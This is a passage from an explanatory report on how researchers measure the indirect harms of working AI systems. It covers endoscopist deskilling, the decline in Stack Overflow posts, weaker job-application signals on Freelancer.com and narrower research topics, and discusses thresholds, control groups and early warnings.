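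4. Add a negative control, such as the share of patients who arrive with a properly emptied bowel.
5. Set a threshold for action, and decide what the action will be, before anyone has a result to defend.
6. Name who holds the data, who will examine them and when.

Researchers who have measured the side effects of AI that works as intended usually couldn't take all of these steps, and most of the doubts about their results come from the missing ones.

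### Endoscopists working without AI

Four Polish centres introduced AI of this kind in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

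The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no centres without AI for comparison, and Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. The four centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors may have had less time for each patient, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

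Another result adds to this doubt. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI, a lower rate than they had found without it a few months earlier. The gap could be due to chance, or busier clinics could have made every examination worse that winter. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that using AI had made the doctors worse at unaided examinations, and that trials comparing aided and unaided examinations in one hospital therefore exaggerate what AI adds.

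A staggered rollout would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from that of the rush of patients. All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other. If two had waited until the summer, they would have had the same rush without the AI.

It is also unclear how much patients were harmed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to support a conclusion.

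In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
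|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of up to about five points, so the trial could have missed a smaller version of the Polish effect. For the less experienced doctors, improvement from two years of practice may have hidden some loss of skill.

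The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. Hospitals that keep using AI are in the same situation as the Polish doctors, so the Norwegian result is only partly reassuring for them.

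The Norwegian researchers had a good source of data in Gastronet, the country's register of endoscopy quality, which already recorded polyps, patients' symptoms and the state of the bowel for routine examinations. A hospital that joins such a register before it buys AI gets much of its baseline from work its doctors do anyway.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold has to allow for chance variation in the detection rate. Suppose the hospitals do as many unaided examinations as the Polish centres did and start from the same detection rate of 28.4%.

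| Act if detection falls by at least | Chance of acting when nothing has changed | Chance of acting when detection has really fallen by 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20% | 96% |
| 4 points | 5% | 81% |
| 6 points | 1% | 50% |

The right threshold depends on how the hospitals will respond to an alarm. If they will only look more closely at their records, 2 points is reasonable, even though it would raise an alarm one time in five when nothing had changed. If they will withdraw the AI, 4 points is safer, perhaps with a second period of data to confirm the fall.

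Subtracting the change at hospitals without AI removes many rival explanations, but it adds those hospitals' chance variation. To keep the error rates shown in the table, the hospitals would need about twice as many examinations in each group.

### Questions that programmers stopped asking

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Weekly posts on the site fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The site had already been shrinking for years, so ChatGPT can't have caused the whole fall.

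OpenAI did not stagger ChatGPT's release for research, but researchers could still make comparisons because it was much less useful or accessible to some people than to others. del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for advanced mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The other two were Russian and Chinese sites for programmers, in countries where ChatGPT was not officially available.

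Using difference-in-differences, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT reduced posts on Stack Overflow by 15% on average over six months, and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. The estimate is causal if Stack Overflow would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison sites, as it had in the months before. They consider 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posts on the comparison sites too.

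The number of posts fell most for widely used programming languages. ChatGPT was trained on more examples of those languages, so this pattern fits the idea that people asked it instead of posting. Votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, which suggests that the lost posts were not just the bad ones.

Reddit, where people mainly go to talk with each other, can serve as a rough negative control. If people had been tiring of online communities in general, Reddit should have shrunk too, but Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that it had no comparable decline. The control is imperfect because some people also ask programming questions on Reddit.

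The comparison sites soon stopped being useful because good models became available in Russia and China, and models in general improved at mathematics. By 2024, no site was clearly unaffected. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had fallen to about 30,000 by May 2024, but without a comparison group, that decline doesn't show how much of it AI caused. Anyone who monitors a popular AI system should expect to lose the comparison group, so they should estimate the system's causal effect early.

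Han and colleagues tracked the kinds of questions people asked until late 2025, but didn't use comparison sites. They had a language model sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. As a check, they looked for a similar shift in topics between 2019 and 2022 and found none.

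A larger share of hard questions doesn't necessarily mean more of them. If the total number of questions fell by more than 72%, people were asking fewer hard questions too:

1 − (15 ÷ 53.8) = 72%

Fewer posts are not a harm in themselves, because many programmers got a faster answer. But people who would have found the answer in public later lose out, as do developers who would have trained new models on it. A count of posts doesn't measure either loss. Sampling new error messages each month and checking how many have a correct public answer would be more useful.

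### Cover letters that no longer help employers

A carefully tailored job application used to show that the applicant had made an effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short online jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each application fitted the job.

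Before language models became common, an application tailored one standard deviation better than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted success.

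To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert modeled the earlier market and then completely removed the signal that letters gave employers. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these changes in actual hiring, and they would be smaller if letters kept some of their value as a signal.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies something closer to a staggered rollout. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote applications, but only for workers on its more expensive membership plans. The paper uses more than five million applications to compare workers with and without access. Access made applications better tailored by 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect but a fairly secure causal estimate. It also seemed to raise the chance that an employer would contact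 the worker by 5.2%, though that result didn't hold up in every check.

The harm reached workers who never had the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so they paid less attention to everybody's tailoring. The correlation between tailoring and hearing from an employer fell by 52%, including for applications written without the tool. This figure only compares before and after, because all employers on the site faced the same change. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month earlier, which may have contributed to the fall. To measure the effect on employers properly, the company would have had to introduce the tool for only some types of job.

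Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages in the five months after the launch. This is consistent with the simulation, which predicted a change mainly in who gets hired, with total hiring falling by just 1.5%. Employers began to rely more on workers' reputations on the site, which may make it harder for newcomers to get a first job. In Galdin and Silbert's model, such visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The share of jobs that goes to able newcomers would therefore be a better outcome to monitor than total hiring.

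Experiments give more direct evidence that AI makes applicants harder to judge. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright gave ChatGPT to job applicants and start-up founders. According to Columbia Business School, access to ChatGPT reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4–9%. But in the researchers' theoretical model, AI can also reduce evaluators' mistakes, depending on how much it improves experts' applications compared with everyone else's.

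Access to data probably affected how quickly researchers could measure these harms. Stack Overflow's posts are public, and *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2023) came out within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, with a first estimate of a 16% fall. Freelancer.com's records are private, and both studies of the site came out more than two years after it introduced its tool. The company's agreement with Galdin and Silbert also let them publish hiring rates only relative to the earlier period. Before release, an organisation that wants outsiders to check for harm should agree on their access to data.

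### More papers, fewer topics

If we measure only the average effect on individuals, we can miss a harm to the group. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics, concentrated in areas with plentiful data, and led to less follow-up work.

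These are associations. Scientists with more money or ambition may be quicker to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. Fields with plenty of data might also have attracted more people without AI. To estimate the causal effect, researchers would need something like a lottery for computing time, so that they could compare the topics winners and losers chose.

*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite, since it found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited. Both results can be true, because twenty papers may each combine ideas in a new way and still all be about protein structures.

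A research funder could monitor the spread of topics with a simple measure:

effective number of topics = 1 ÷ (sum of each topic's squared share)

If ten topics each have 10% of the papers, the answer is 10. If one topic has half the papers and the other nine share the rest equally, the answer is 3.6, even though all ten topics still exist. The funder should calculate this across all its grants, because no single laboratory would notice the change.

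In both science and programming, the largest changes came in areas with plentiful data. Scientists moved towards those areas, and programmers asked fewer public questions about them. An analyst with a limited budget could start by monitoring such areas.

### Harms through markets and queues

Some indirect harms reach people through a market, even if they never use AI. AI data centres need large amounts of memory, which phones also need, so growing demand from data centres could make phones more expensive.

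Suppose phone prices rise by 30%. A phone that cost $180 will cost $234, and someone who can only just afford $180 may go without. Counting the phones sold for under $200 would exaggerate this harm, because the phone would drop out of the count even if the same person still bought it.

A price rise could have causes other than AI, so an economist could compare price changes for devices with a lot of memory and devices with little. Electric shavers could serve as a negative control, because they share some of a phone's costs, such as batteries and shipping, but need almost no memory. AI developers don't have this data, so someone in the phone trade or at a consumer agency would have to do the monitoring.

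Other harms build up as a backlog grows. Suppose AI reports 200 security flaws a week to a software project's maintainers, who can fix 50 a week. The backlog grows by 150 a week, so after ten weeks it contains 1,500 flaws. If the maintainers deal with them in order, a flaw reported at that point waits 30 weeks.

Reports of flaws found by AI do harm if they make maintainers slower to fix something more urgent. A long queue of reports doesn't prove this, since the flaws existed before AI found them. To check, researchers could track how long maintainers take to fix serious flaws reported by people, and compare projects that receive many AI reports with projects that receive few. A company could agree in advance to send only the most serious reports once those fixes take longer than 90 days. Holding back the rest is also risky, because attackers with similar AI may find the same flaws.

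### Who saw these effects coming

Well before anyone measured the effect, specialists warned that AI might erode endoscopists' skills. In 2019, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) published a guideline suggesting that doctors might use AI in colonoscopy if good studies showed that it was accurate enough. The guideline listed "endoscopist deskilling" among the risks to consider but did not estimate how large it might be. Budzyń and Romańczyk later told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most. If the Polish result is right, the specialists foresaw that skills would decline but not by how much, much like the trauma doctors who foresaw the loss of organ donors.

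On 2 December 2022, two days after ChatGPT's release, Vincent warned in *The Paradox of Reuse* that chatbots could keep people from visiting the sites whose posts the chatbots had learned from. He named Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. He drew an analogy with search engines, because researchers had already pointed out that they answered questions with text from Wikipedia and so gave people less reason to visit it. Vincent added that fewer visitors could mean fewer contributors, since contributors start out as visitors. The steady fall in Stack Overflow posts began about eight weeks after his warning.

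Vincent also warned that there might be no data left to train the next model. That hasn't happened, and models have become far better at programming since. But AI companies did take some precautions, so it might be a mistake to score the warning as a false alarm. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use its content.

Employers on Freelancer.com began to give less weight to tailored applications within a month of the tool's launch in April 2023. Warnings about academic reference letters came too late to count as forecasts of this change. In September 2023, the writer Cory Doctorow described how chatbots would make these letters less valuable. Doctorow (2023) reasoned from people's incentives that students would ask for more letters, professors would agree more readily, and readers would use chatbots to summarise them. Mollick (2024) observed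 that a reference is persuasive partly because it takes a professor's time.

Economists could have made the prediction earlier from Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling. In that theory, effort can reveal ability when the effort is easier for more able people, so a tool that removes the effort for everybody should weaken the signal.

| Effect | Best evidence so far | Earliest known warning | Method behind the warning |
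|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists find fewer adenomas without AI | Before-and-after comparison, with conflicting results elsewhere | ESGE, 2019 | Judgement of specialists |
| Fewer public questions from programmers | Causal estimate to spring 2023, trend since then | Vincent, December 2022 | Analogy and tracing dependencies |
| Applications tell employers less | Experiments, and a before-and-after comparison of real hiring | None known from before April 2023 | Signalling theory could have predicted it |
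| Science covers fewer topics | Association | Not established | – |

"Not established" means only that it is unclear who first gave a warning, if anyone did. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues came close to warning of the effect on science in 2024, when they wrote that relying on a few models could draw people's attention towards mainstream topics. But they were writing about how people search for information, not how scientists choose their research.

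This record can't show how often such warnings are wrong, because it starts with effects that researchers have already noticed. To count false alarms, someone would have to collect the warnings published in, say, December 2022 and check every one.
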